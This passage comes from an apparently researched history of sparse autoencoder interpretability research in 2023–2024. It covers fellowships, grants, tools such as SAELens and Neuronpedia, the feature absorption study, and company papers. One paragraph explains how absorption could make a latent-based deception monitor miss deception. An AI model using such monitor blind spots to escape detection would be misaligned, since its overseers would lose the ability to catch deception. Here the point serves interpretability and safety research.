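Nanda has told applicants that his main role is to lend fellows his research taste while they develop their own, which includes helping them choose a good problem and recognise when to abandon one. He gives them a long list of suggested problems and lets them propose others, but says he will be more excited by topics that match his interests. He wrote this in 2025, after he had become less enthusiastic about SAEs, so it describes his general approach rather than what he told the winter 2023 trainees, though it fits what they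 reported.

He also backed SAEs with money. Manifund lists his grants as a regrantor, and the first three were all for SAE research:

- $4,000 to train open-source SAEs
- $55,000 for four to six months of independent work on improving them
- $11,000 for a project on understanding their latents

Nanda's next sizable grant paid $16,047 for computing power for four MATS fellows who were scaling up a new method before a conference deadline. The large funders behind MATS showed no sign of choosing SAEs as a research topic, but Nanda, who was also the fellows' mentor, did choose to fund SAE work.

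There is less evidence that fellows arrived wanting to work on SAEs in particular. They had chosen mechanistic interpretability, because the application required hours of work on a problem in that field. Kissane had made an online wiki about attention heads in 2023, so attention was probably his interest as much as Nanda's, but Nanda suggested studying it with an SAE. Dunefsky and Chlenski were at Yale and Columbia and could presumably have done some research without MATS, but nothing suggests it would have been on transcoders.

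If Nanda had preferred another method that winter, several of his fellows would probably have spent the year on that instead. The field as a whole would have changed less, because other groups were already training SAEs on attention layers and Anthropic was already experimenting with transcoders. Nanda's own enthusiasm also came from Anthropic's work. Its paper had prompted his replication, and a conversation with an Anthropic researcher led to the transcoder project.

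## Joseph Bloom's path from small grants to shared tools and mentoring

Joseph Bloom was in the same winter stream as the fellows who worked on attention layers and transcoders, but he arrived with his own funding. He later became better known for mentoring and for tools that other people used than for any paper he wrote as a fellow. He reported publicly on what his first grant paid for and when he changed subject.

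### A grant for something else

Bloom had studied computational biology and statistics and worked as a data scientist at a software company. In July 2023, six months into his independent research, he received $25,000 through Manifund to work on trajectory models, which are transformers that learn from records of an agent's moves. He hoped to use a small trajectory model to learn how a network represents goals.

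By October he and a collaborator, Jay Bailey, had found and altered some internal representations in a model that moves around a simple grid. Bloom then studied with Matthew Watkins how the language model GPT-J stores the spelling of words. Such models receive tokens rather than letters, but they still encode a good deal of information about which letters each token contains. Bloom and Watkins found directions that represent individual letters and edited them. When they deleted a letter, to their surprise, the model tended to predict a later letter from the same word.

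In a progress report on Manifund, Bloom admitted that neither result had been very popular and he could not claim to have advanced the field much. He had bet on language models being harder to interpret than they turned out to be. He wrote the report around the start of 2024, after about two months on SAEs, so he must have switched in late 2023, soon after Cunningham's team and Anthropic published their papers. Before switching, he consulted his two main funders, who agreed, and Nanda, who supported the change.

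So no funder steered Bloom towards SAEs. His funders had backed a different project, and they helped by letting him drop it.

Bloom had another six months of funding from LightSpeed Grants, and he turned down both MATS's funding and its offer to pay for his flights. He did accept supervision from Nanda and Arthur Conmy and the company of the other fellows, so any effect the programme had on him came through these people.

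In his report, Bloom also asked whether SAEs captured all the information in the activations, and whether they systematically misrepresented any of it, since a method that favours few active latents might not find the concepts the model really uses. He returned to the second question that summer, as a mentor.

### Twelve autoencoders for GPT-2 Small

On 2 February 2024, Bloom released an SAE for each of GPT2-Small's 12 layers (Bloom, 2024, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*). Each SAE had 24,576 latents, 32 times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. The table gives his figures for four of the layers, numbered from 0.

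| Layer | Latents active per token | Latents that ever fire | Loss with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 80% | 3.32 |
| 5 | 44 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |
| Original model | | | 3.3 |

Training had also become much cheaper. In his grant report, Bloom had estimated that a set of 12 SAEs would cost about $400. A week before the release, training one SAE with 50,000 latents still took him 20 hours and cost about $10. The new ones took about three hours each, so at the same hourly price the whole set would cost roughly $18.

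Bloom credited much of this to advice from Anthropic, some of it only days old. A latent that never fires gets no training signal and stays dead, so researchers had been restarting dead latents at intervals and waiting for the SAE to recover. Anthropic's January update described an alternative called ghost gradients, which adds a loss term that pushes dead latents towards what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

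Within a day, someone pointed out a bug in Bloom's code for ghost gradients. He ran more tests and concluded that the SAEs were still good, but that the later layers had few dead latents mainly because he had made the dictionaries smaller, so his explanation for the improvement had been partly wrong.

Readers also questioned how good the SAEs were. One noted that replacing a single layer increased the loss by 0.3, roughly the gap between Pythia-410M and a Pythia model almost seven times its size. Bloom agreed to call the reconstructions good only in comparison with his earlier ones. Another reader ran separate evaluation code on two of the layers and got much worse losses than Bloom had, although Logan Riggs reportedly got figures closer to Bloom's. Bloom and this reader compared code and tested each other's SAEs in the comments, which is only practical when the trained weights are public.

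### From a puzzle game to a browser for latents

The most useful comment on Bloom's post came from Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. Lin hoped Bloom wouldn't mind that he had already uploaded the first 3,000 or so latents from each layer to his website, Neuronpedia, where anyone could look through them.

Neuronpedia had started in the summer of 2023 as a game. Players looked at text that activated a neuron in GPT-2 Small and tried to explain what the neuron responded to, and a language model scored their answers. Austin Chen of Manifund gave the project its first funding, $2,500 from his regranting budget. His comments appear on Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, which Lin later rewrote to match the site's new purpose. Chen thought the website was very well made and that the work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000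 at market rates. He was unsure whether the game would catch on, and even less sure that it would be useful for AI safety. Another commenter enjoyed the game but couldn't see the point of naming neurons.

Chen now calls this one of his most prescient grants. It was a good bet on Lin, but the grant had nothing to do with SAEs. It was also a retroactive award for a demo that Lin had already built.

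Another funder added $25,000. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But single neurons were poor units to explain, for the same reasons that had led researchers to SAEs, and Lin had expected to need to move beyond them. Bloom's release gave him about 295,000 latents to show instead.

The grants had run out by 9 February, a week after the release. Lin was paying the bills himself, working more than 70 hours a week, and asking for $250,000 to cover a year. By the time Neuronpedia relaunched in late March, the Long-Term Future Fund had agreed to support it for a year, Bloom was helping to direct it, and Lin was retiring the game. The site then had more than 600,000 pages for individual latents, including those from Kissane and Krzyzanowski's attention SAEs.

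### What a beginner could do without training anything

Before studying a latent, a newcomer starting from scratch had to train an SAE, run it over a large amount of text, record where each latent fired and write code to display the results. Even at Bloom's lower prices, this took skill and time.

Bloom turned his training code into SAELens, a Python library. Bloom and Chanin's *SAELens Training* shows that a few lines of code are enough to download one of the GPT-2 Small SAEs. A user can then run the SAE alongside the language model and see which latents are active. The library can also train new SAEs.

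People can use Neuronpedia without writing code. Each latent has a dashboard, a page that shows the passages on which it fires most strongly. Callum McDougall, who also wrote teaching material on SAEs, had built the display by reproducing one of Anthropic's. Visitors to the relaunched site could read an automatic explanation of a latent, though the team admitted that these explanations were often not very good. They could also type in new text to see whether the latent fired, or enter a prompt to see which latents responded to it.

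The option to type in new text matters because a dashboard only shows where a latent fires. If every passage on it features a word beginning with S, a reader could easily conclude that the latent detects words beginning with S, without seeing the S-words that it misses. Bloom warned in his February post that strongly activating examples "can be very misleading", and suggested looking for misleading dashboards as a beginner's project.

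Several kinds of evidence suggest that people used these tools:

- Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page includes SAEs from OpenAI and Apollo Research as well as Bloom's.
- Google DeepMind (2024) used Neuronpedia for the public demo of Gemma Scope, its large collection of SAEs.
- CCN's *Keynote & Tutorial* (2024) describes a session at a neuroscience conference in which participants tried Neuronpedia.
- By March 2025, Lin counted more than 60 million latents and other units from 11 models on the site.
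- Nous Research's *SAELens*, a guide written for an AI agent, calls SAELens the primary library for SAEs and gives it more than 1,100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The size of Neuronpedia's database reflects how much the team processed, not how many people looked at it, and starring a project on GitHub takes one click. Adoption by other research groups is better evidence that the tools were useful, because those groups had the skill to build their own.

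Bloom, Lin and Curt Tigges later formed Decode Research. When they needed computing power to make 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, Nanda suggested that they apply to Manifund and wrote that he expected to fund at least part of the cost. The application is listed on Manifund as *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*. Nanda had mentored Bloom and was one of the researchers behind Gemma Scope, so he was proposing to use a charitable budget to make his own team's SAEs easier to browse. Outsiders benefited too, but this again shows how few people were involved in these decisions.

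### Sparse autoencoders in the ARENA course

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a short course in London that teaches the engineering skills needed for AI safety research. McDougall wrote SAE exercises for its third round. After talking to Nanda and others in MATS's interpretability streams, he published them separately by December 2023 as *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*. Five of the seven sets covered superposition and related theory, and two covered SAEs.

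McDougall greatly expanded the exercises during the fourth round, and the October 2024 version relies heavily on SAELens and Neuronpedia. Learners rebuild the parts of a dashboard, use attention SAEs to study the indirect object identification task, and interpret transcoders. Nanda's fellows had published their first work on attention SAEs and transcoders earlier that year, so their research quickly became course material. The exercises run in a web browser and come with solutions, so people can use them without a place on the course.

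ARENA's fourth round ran from 2 September to 4 October 2024. It took 33 people from about 350 applicants, up from 11 people in the previous round. One week covered transformers and mechanistic interpretability, with SAEs as one of many topics. On average, participants thought that week's material would have taken them 3.7 weeks to learn alone, even with the exercises. These are guesses by people who had just enjoyed the course, but they suggest that good teaching saved them a few weeks.

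Open Philanthropy supported ARENA in November 2023 and again in July 2024. The second grant was for £245,895, or about $318,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, which reproduces the grant's description. If all of it went to the fourth round, as one reader of ARENA's report assumed, it came to about $9,600 per participant. Stipends alone cost about $12,000 per MATS fellow the previous winter. ARENA paid for travel and accommodation but gave no stipends, so only people who could go a month without pay could attend.

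### A latent that misses the word "short"

In the summer of 2024, Bloom supervised a project at LASR Labs, another fellowship in London, that led to one of the most important criticisms of SAEs from the boom years. LASR Labs ran for 12 weeks, from 1 July to 20 September, in an office shared with ARENA and MATS's extension phase. Teams of four worked with a supervisor to write an academic paper. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010 to the programme.

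In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied whether an SAE has a reliable latent for the first letter of a word. The task was deliberately simple, and its right answer is always known, whereas nobody can say for certain which sentences are deceptive. Bloom had worked on spelling in language models the year before, so the choice of task was probably partly his.

The team gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, prompts that contained examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the residual stream at the new word. They then used the known answers to train a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that detects one direction in the activations. The probes did well, so the residual stream contained the first-letter information. For each letter,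 the researchers picked the SAE latent that detected the direction closest to the probe's.

They scored these latents on precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall, the share of the right words it fires on. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect classifier gets 1. No SAE did as well as the probes. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

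In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. It had an F1 score of 0.81 and fired on most S-words the team tried, but it didn't fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085 fired instead, and its dashboard suggested that it simply detected "short" in its various forms.

But latent 1085 also contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually did on S-words. It therefore added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

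To check whether the model used this, Chanin and colleagues turned off one latent at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. It fell far more when they turned off latent 1085 than when they turned off any other. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the S of "short" from a latent that appeared to be about something else. The researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

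#### Why training rewards absorption

A small calculation shows why an SAE would learn this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", where s and t have length 1 and are at right angles. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation for "sun" is s, and the activation for "short" is s + t, because "short" also starts with S.

The natural dictionary has one latent for s and one for t. The alternative keeps the latent for s but replaces the latent for t with one for (s + t)/√2.

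| Word | Activation | Codes with separate latents | Codes with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | s | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | s + t | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly. The L1 penalty on "short" is 2α with separate latents and 1.41α with absorption, so training leads to absorption. A penalty that counts active latents has the same effect, because "short" activates one latent with absorption and two without it.

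For this to work, the first latent has to fire on "sun" but not on "short". The encoder can do this by using the direction s − t, which gives 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The latent's output direction is still s, so anyone who looks only at that direction sees a perfect "starts with S" latent and misses that it fails to fire on "short".

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of set-up, and demonstrated it in a toy experiment. They made artificial activations from four features at right angles and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the team changed the data so that the second feature fired only when the first did, the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent came to represent both features. The other two latents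 still recovered their features perfectly.

This experiment rules out several simple explanations. The dictionary was the right size, the features didn't overlap, and the SAE was trained on 100 million examples. The problem came from combining a hierarchy, in which one feature always implies another, with a penalty on using more latents.

The encoder can only do this if a latent can detect one direction and write another. Tied weights, which Cunningham and colleagues used, prevent that. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up post, tying the weights removed absorption from the toy models. A tied latent that writes s must also detect s, so it fires on "short". The result may not carry over to language models, where features overlap and separate weights help the SAE distinguish them.

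#### How common it was

To count absorption automatically, the team looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for that letter activated. They counted a word as absorbed if turning off one particular latent hurt the model's spelling much more than turning off any other, and if that latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

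Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. They tested hundreds of Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, and a smaller number that they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Some of these used the L1 penalty, and others used TopK. The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or fewer active at a time. This is awkward, because researchers had hoped that larger dictionaries and greater sparsity would make SAEs better.

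The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the test misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent still fires weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to another position in the text. However, the team chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, so the exact rates depend on their judgement.

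Absorption differs from the feature splitting that Anthropic had described. In one SAE, for example, the latent for words starting with L had split into one for capitals and one for lower case. Someone who finds both can easily combine them. With absorption, the exceptions follow no pattern a person would guess, and finding them all would mean checking every specific latent for a trace of the general feature.

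It may also help explain an odd result from Nanda's stream. When Bussmann, Leask and their colleagues split the latent for Einstein into parts, one part was "starts with E", as one would expect if the Einstein latent had absorbed the feature for the name's first letter.

The study's main weakness is that it tests only one kind of feature in language models. A word's spelling never changes, so "short" always implies "starts with S", which makes spelling an unusually favourable case for absorption. Many important concepts have less strict relationships. In the follow-up post's toy models, absorption could still occur when features usually, but not always, appeared together, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. Absorption is therefore likely to affect other concepts, but the first-letter task can't measure how much.

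If it does, the consequences for safety are serious. Someone monitoring a latent for deception might see nothing because a more specific latent for one type of deception had fired instead. A spelling probe can catch this failure because the researchers already know the answers, but the failure is much harder to find when nobody knows which concept to test. *Looking for Feature Absorption Automatically* (2025) proposed searching for pairs of latents that have similar effects but never fire on the same token, and reported that this didn't work in practice.

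Chanin and colleagues presented the result in a talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2025. Several people who had built the tools and courses, including Bloom, Lin and McDougall, also worked with Chanin on *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs.

### How much the early grants explain

Manifund presents Bloom and Neuronpedia together as one of its best results, writing that Bloom used his $25,000 to release SAELens and work with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope. That account, from a post asking for donations, overstates the grant's role. By Manifund's figures, the money paid for six months of research starting in July 2023, and Bloom spent most of that time on other subjects. LightSpeed Grants also paid for the work behind the February release, and Gemma Scope came out a year after Manifund's grant. Manifund also picked these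 cases because they had gone well, so they are little evidence of what a typical $25,000 grant achieves.

Still, the early money kept Bloom in research until he found a better idea. It was also flexible enough that he could start on that idea within weeks, without a new application.

It is easier to estimate what would have happened without his SAEs. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists Apollo Research's SAEs for the same model under May 2024 and OpenAI's under June, so without Bloom, beginners would probably have waited three or four months longer for a public set. Neuronpedia would have been harder to replace. A company can release SAEs with a paper and do no further work on them, but somebody has to keep a website running, add other people's models and answer their requests. Academic researchers get little credit for that work, and Lin was close to running out of money when the Long-Term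 Future Fund funded him. If philanthropy made a lasting difference to SAE research, funding Neuronpedia is one of the likelier ways it did so.

The tools also made criticism easier. Chanin and colleagues used SAELens for their toy experiments and Neuronpedia to examine latents, and most of the SAEs they tested came from Google DeepMind. They could spend 12 weeks looking for a flaw because they didn't first have to build what they were testing. Chanin wasn't a complete newcomer, though, since he was also at University College London, and he became a maintainer of SAELens.

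Bloom has since joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. MATS lists him as its Head of Model Transparency. Within months of finishing his own fellowship, he had passed SAEs on to a new group of fellows, as the creation and amplification explanations would predict, but he also passed on his doubts about the method. Anthropic's researchers had also noticed by July 2024 that latents missed more cases than expected, so someone would probably have explained the problem soon anyway. The LASR Labs team explained it first, using fellowship funding and a former fellow's tools.

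## Work at companies and universities outside the fellowships

When Neel Nanda's winter fellows arrived in Berkeley in January 2024, Anthropic was already training SAEs on much larger models than theirs. Anthropic's update for that month describes latents from an eight-layer model and mentions early results from models with billions of parameters, including a latent that responded to the idea of uniqueness in many languages. This work must have started before the fellows had results, so the fellows can't have prompted it.

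Between April and August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published five large SAE studies, none of them a fellowship project. These studies are the closest thing to a comparison group for the fellows' research. University researchers also published SAE work in those months, mostly on much smaller models.

### Anthropic and Claude 3 Sonnet

After *Towards Monosemanticity*, the main doubt about SAEs was whether they would work on a commercial model. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by training three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. All three used activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where the team expected to find abstract features.

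The design had changed little since the one-layer study. The main difference was in the sparsity penalty, which now multiplies each code by the length of its direction:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁‖d₁‖ + c₂‖d₂‖ + …)

Earlier SAEs had to keep every direction at unit length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking an activation and lengthening its direction to match. That change doesn't lower this penalty, so the constraint is no longer needed.

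Training on a large model takes a lot of computing power, so the team first trained many SAEs with different numbers of latents and training steps. The lowest loss they could reach with a given amount of computing power followed a power law, a regular curve that they could extend to larger amounts. They used this curve to decide how long to train the largest SAE.

Many of the resulting latents were more abstract than those from the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to flattery, deception or security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the deception latents, because a model can represent lying without ever lying. They chose the latents they describe in most detail because those were easy to interpret.

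The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead latents, those that never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest SAE had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones.

### OpenAI and GPT-4

Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which reported a much smaller share of dead latents. The team trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% of them were dead. To prevent dead latents, the team started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term similar to Anthropic's ghost gradients. In tests without these measures, up to 90% of the latents were dead.

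They also replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013. TopK SAEs gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than ordinary SAEs, and the advantage grew with dictionary size.

In the same study, the number of tokens needed to finish training an SAE on GPT-4 grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so ten times as many latents need about 4.5 times as many tokens. Training compute depends on the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens, so it rises about 45-fold. Larger language models also needed larger SAEs to reach the same error.

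Gao and colleagues were unusually frank about how much their SAE missed. It scored 98.2% on the loss-recovered scale that Nanda and his fellows used, but that scale's baseline is setting the residual stream to zero, which is so destructive that even a poor SAE scores well. So they also reported that, with the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a language model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

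They also tested whether latents matched 61 known categories, such as the language of a text, and whether each latent affected only a few of the model's predictions. Larger dictionaries generally did better on these tests, but they wrote that a large fraction of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

### Google DeepMind's two new designs

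Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda led, spent the spring and summer on the same trade-off. The team first tried to stop the L1 penalty from shrinking active codes. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey had drawn attention to this problem in February and proposed correcting the codes after training.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, instead split the encoder's job in two. One part, the gate, decides whether a latent is active, and the other decides how strongly:

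cᵢ = ReLU(mᵢ · x + bᵢ) if gᵢ · x + aᵢ > 0, and otherwise cᵢ = 0

The penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the values of active latents. The vectors mᵢ and gᵢ point in the same direction and differ only in length, so using both adds few parameters. An on-off gate provides no gradient for training, so the researchers added a third loss term that penalizes errors in reconstructing the activation from the gate's own readings.

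They tested the design on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Gated SAEs take up to 50% more computation to train, so the team gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair (196,608 against 131,072 on Gemma-7B). At one layer of that model, with about 28 latents active per token, the ordinary SAE added 0.49 to the loss and the gated one 0.25. At many of the places they tested, a Gated SAE needed half as many active latents as an ordinary one for the same accuracy.

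Correcting shrinkage accounted for only a small part of the benefit. When the researchers froze an ordinary SAE's directions and corrected only the strength of its codes, most of the gap remained, which suggests that the penalty had also distorted the directions.

By July the team had a simpler design. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, returned to a single encoder but gave each latent a threshold, θ. If z is the encoder's reading for a latent, then

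c = z if z > θ, and otherwise c = 0

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

Suppose a latent reads 2 when its feature is present and, because of interference from other features, 0.5 when it is absent. ReLU keeps both readings. Subtracting 0.5 from every reading removes the false one but also reduces the true one to 1.5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 sets the false reading to 0 and leaves the true one at 2.

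The threshold, θ, is hard to learn. Moving it slightly usually changes nothing for any single activation, so there is again no slope to follow. But the average loss over many activations changes smoothly, because a few always lie close to the threshold. The researchers estimated the slope from those few alone. Training then moves the threshold to the point where dropping a borderline activation would increase the error as much as it reduces the penalty.

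On Gemma 2 9B, with 131,072 latents, JumpReLU was more accurate than Gated SAEs at the same sparsity and at least as accurate as TopK. The team called it a "mild improvement".

None of this showed that the latents had become easier to understand. In the test of Gated SAEs, raters who did not know which design they were judging scored the Gated latents 0.13 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 2, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In the JumpReLU study, five raters judged 405 latents and found all three designs about equally interpretable. Researchers probably put so much work into accuracy and sparsity because both are easy to measure.

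Glen Taggart published a threshold method similar to JumpReLU in the same spring as Gated SAEs, and the DeepMind team says the work was done in parallel. OpenAI's TopK followed in June. At least three groups therefore found ways to separate choosing which latents are active from measuring their strength within a few months, which makes it hard to believe that any one group was essential.

### Gemma Scope

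In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU SAEs for other people to use. The release covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B version, with separate SAEs for each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. The dictionaries range from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. The main set has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity.

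Producing the Gemma Scope autoencoders took more than 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of disk space (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes). No fellowship or small grant could have paid for work on this scale. The team shared the autoencoders because the cost of training them had kept researchers outside industry from studying larger models.

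| Study | Language model | Latents per SAE | Change in method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated SAEs, April 2024 | One-layer model, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | Up to 131,072 | Separate gate and strength | Half as many active latents for similar accuracy |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity*, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 to 34 million | New penalty and scaling laws | Abstract latents in a commercial model |
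| OpenAI's study, June 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-2 small | Up to 16 million | TopK and fewer dead latents | Predictable gains from larger dictionaries |
| JumpReLU, July 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | A learned threshold for each latent | Accuracy equal to or slightly above TopK |
| Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU on every layer of two models | Over 400 public SAEs |

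### University research

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), the best-known university paper, examined what SAEs are useful for. Marks, Rager and colleagues were mainly from Northeastern University, MIT and the Technion in Israel. They trained SAEs on all the layers of Pythia-70M, closely following Anthropic's recipe, and looked for the latents behind particular behaviours.

They start with a pair of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number that measures the behaviour, here the model's preference for "are" over "is". To find out how much a latent matters, one could change its code from the first prompt's value to the second's and run the model again. With tens of thousands of latents at each of many places in the model, that would take far too long. They estimate the effects instead:

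effect of a latent ≈ (code on second prompt − code on first prompt) × slope

The slope is how quickly the preference changes as the code changes, and a single backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all latents. If a code rises from 0.2 to 1.2 and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is 0.5. The researchers averaged slopes at ten points between the two values to make the estimate more accurate. The latents with the largest effects, and the connections between them, form the circuit.

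With SAEs, fewer than 100 units accounted for most of the model's behaviour on four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the SAEs' advantage, because some of their units were reconstruction errors, which nobody can interpret. One 86-unit circuit that the team examined by hand accounted for only 21% of the behaviour.

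Their second experiment is more persuasive. They trained a profession classifier on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then looked through the latents in its circuit and switched off those that seemed to be about gender.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| With gender latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% |
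| After retraining as well | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Ideal classifier, for comparison | 93.0% | 49.4% |

Guessing gender at random would score 50%, so the edited classifier had almost stopped using gender. The person editing it did not need gender-balanced examples of professions or to know in advance that gender was the problem. This is a practical use of SAEs with a clear measure of success, though on a very small model.

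The clearest case of SAE research separate from the fellowships is the work of a group at Fudan University in Shanghai. He, Ge and colleagues there studied attention outputs and indirect object identification in parallel with Nanda's fellows. The group probably also produced Llama Scope, a later collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) cites. The Fudan researchers have no known link to MATS, so the overlap with the fellows' work suggests that these projects were fairly obvious next steps.

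However, a researcher's affiliation doesn't show who funded the work. University groups can hold philanthropic grants, and Can Rager, the second author of the circuits paper, had no institutional affiliation at the time. These papers show that research happened outside the fellowships, but not necessarily that it would have happened without philanthropy.

### How separate the company work was

The companies' author lists include several former MATS fellows. *Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors, including Hoagy Cunningham, the fellow on the September 2023 paper, and Callum McDougall, another former fellow. Neither is named as a core contributor, and Anthropic planned to scale up SAEs before any fellow had results on large models, so the paper would almost certainly have appeared without them. McDougall appears to have moved to Google later, since *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised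 Fine Tuning* (2026) lists *Gemma Scope 2*, the 2025 successor to Gemma Scope, under his name.

Former fellows played a larger part in the work at Google DeepMind. Arthur Conmy, whom Nanda had supervised at MATS, was a co-first author of the Gated SAE paper and ran many of its main experiments. He also led the public release of Gemma Scope's code and SAEs. Nanda helped lead all three projects and was a MATS mentor throughout.

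The team also built on fellows' results. Lieberum and colleagues credit Kissane and colleagues for the choice of where to place the attention SAEs, and Dunefsky and colleagues for the transcoders in the release. The raters in the Gated SAE study viewed latents in McDougall's open-source display. The problem that Gated SAEs addressed came partly from MATS too, since Sharkey was a mentor there and MATS lists Wright among its fellows.

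OpenAI's paper seems the least connected to the fellowships, since none of its authors is known to have been a fellow or mentor. Gao and colleagues do, however, thank Cunningham, Logan Riggs, Nanda and Sharkey for "valuable discussions", along with several people at Anthropic.

People and ideas also moved from the companies to the fellowships. MATS's page on its summer 2024 cohort lists 35 papers, 11 of them about SAEs. Nanda or Conmy, both at Google DeepMind, co-wrote seven of those 11. Two of that summer's fellows, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Balcells Obeso, tested Gemma Scope before its release.

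### A small tally

A rough count of how often fellows appear on prominent papers needs a list chosen without reference to the fellowships. The list used here consists of *Gemma Scope* and the SAE papers from September 2023 onwards that Lieberum and colleagues cite in its introduction or its summary of SAE designs, excluding forum posts. Of these ten papers, the only one not yet mentioned is *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, in which Engels and colleagues describe features that form circles instead of single directions.

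| People on the paper | Papers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A fellow at the time | Cunningham and colleagues; Dunefsky and colleagues | 2 |
| Only a former fellow or a mentor | *Scaling Monosemanticity*; Gated SAEs; JumpReLU; *Gemma Scope* | 4 |
| Neither, as far as is known | Bricken and colleagues; Gao and colleagues; Marks and colleagues; Engels and colleagues | 4 |

The list stops in August 2024. Extending it to the end of the year would add the absorption study by Chanin and colleagues and the BatchTopK paper to the first group, and probably Llama Scope to the last. The totals would then be four, four and five.

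By this count, fellows did not dominate the prominent research, but most of the papers had at least one author from the programmes. The last group has looser ties to the programmes. Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, had advised Marius Hobbhahn during Hobbhahn's fellowship. Rager became a MATS fellow a few months after *Sparse Feature Circuits* came out. Wes Gurnee, who worked with Engels, also wrote a paper with Nanda and two MATS fellows.

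The rule is biased toward the fellows' work, because Nanda and Conmy helped write *Gemma Scope* and knew that work well. Leaving out forum posts creates a bias against the fellows, since it excludes Bloom's SAEs and the first report on attention layers. The tally also counts a project that filled 20 pebibytes of disk the same as one that ran on a single graphics card. Authorship is not evidence of who had the idea or who paid, and MATS's published lists may omit some fellows.

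Published counts don't separate fellows' papers from those written at companies and universities. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues includes 18 SAE studies from 2024, and one MATS cohort produced 11 papers. The cohort's true share must be smaller than 11 in 18, because some of its papers appeared in 2025 and the survey probably missed many studies. It still seems likely that fellows wrote a larger share of ordinary SAE papers than of the famous ones.

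### What the companies left undone

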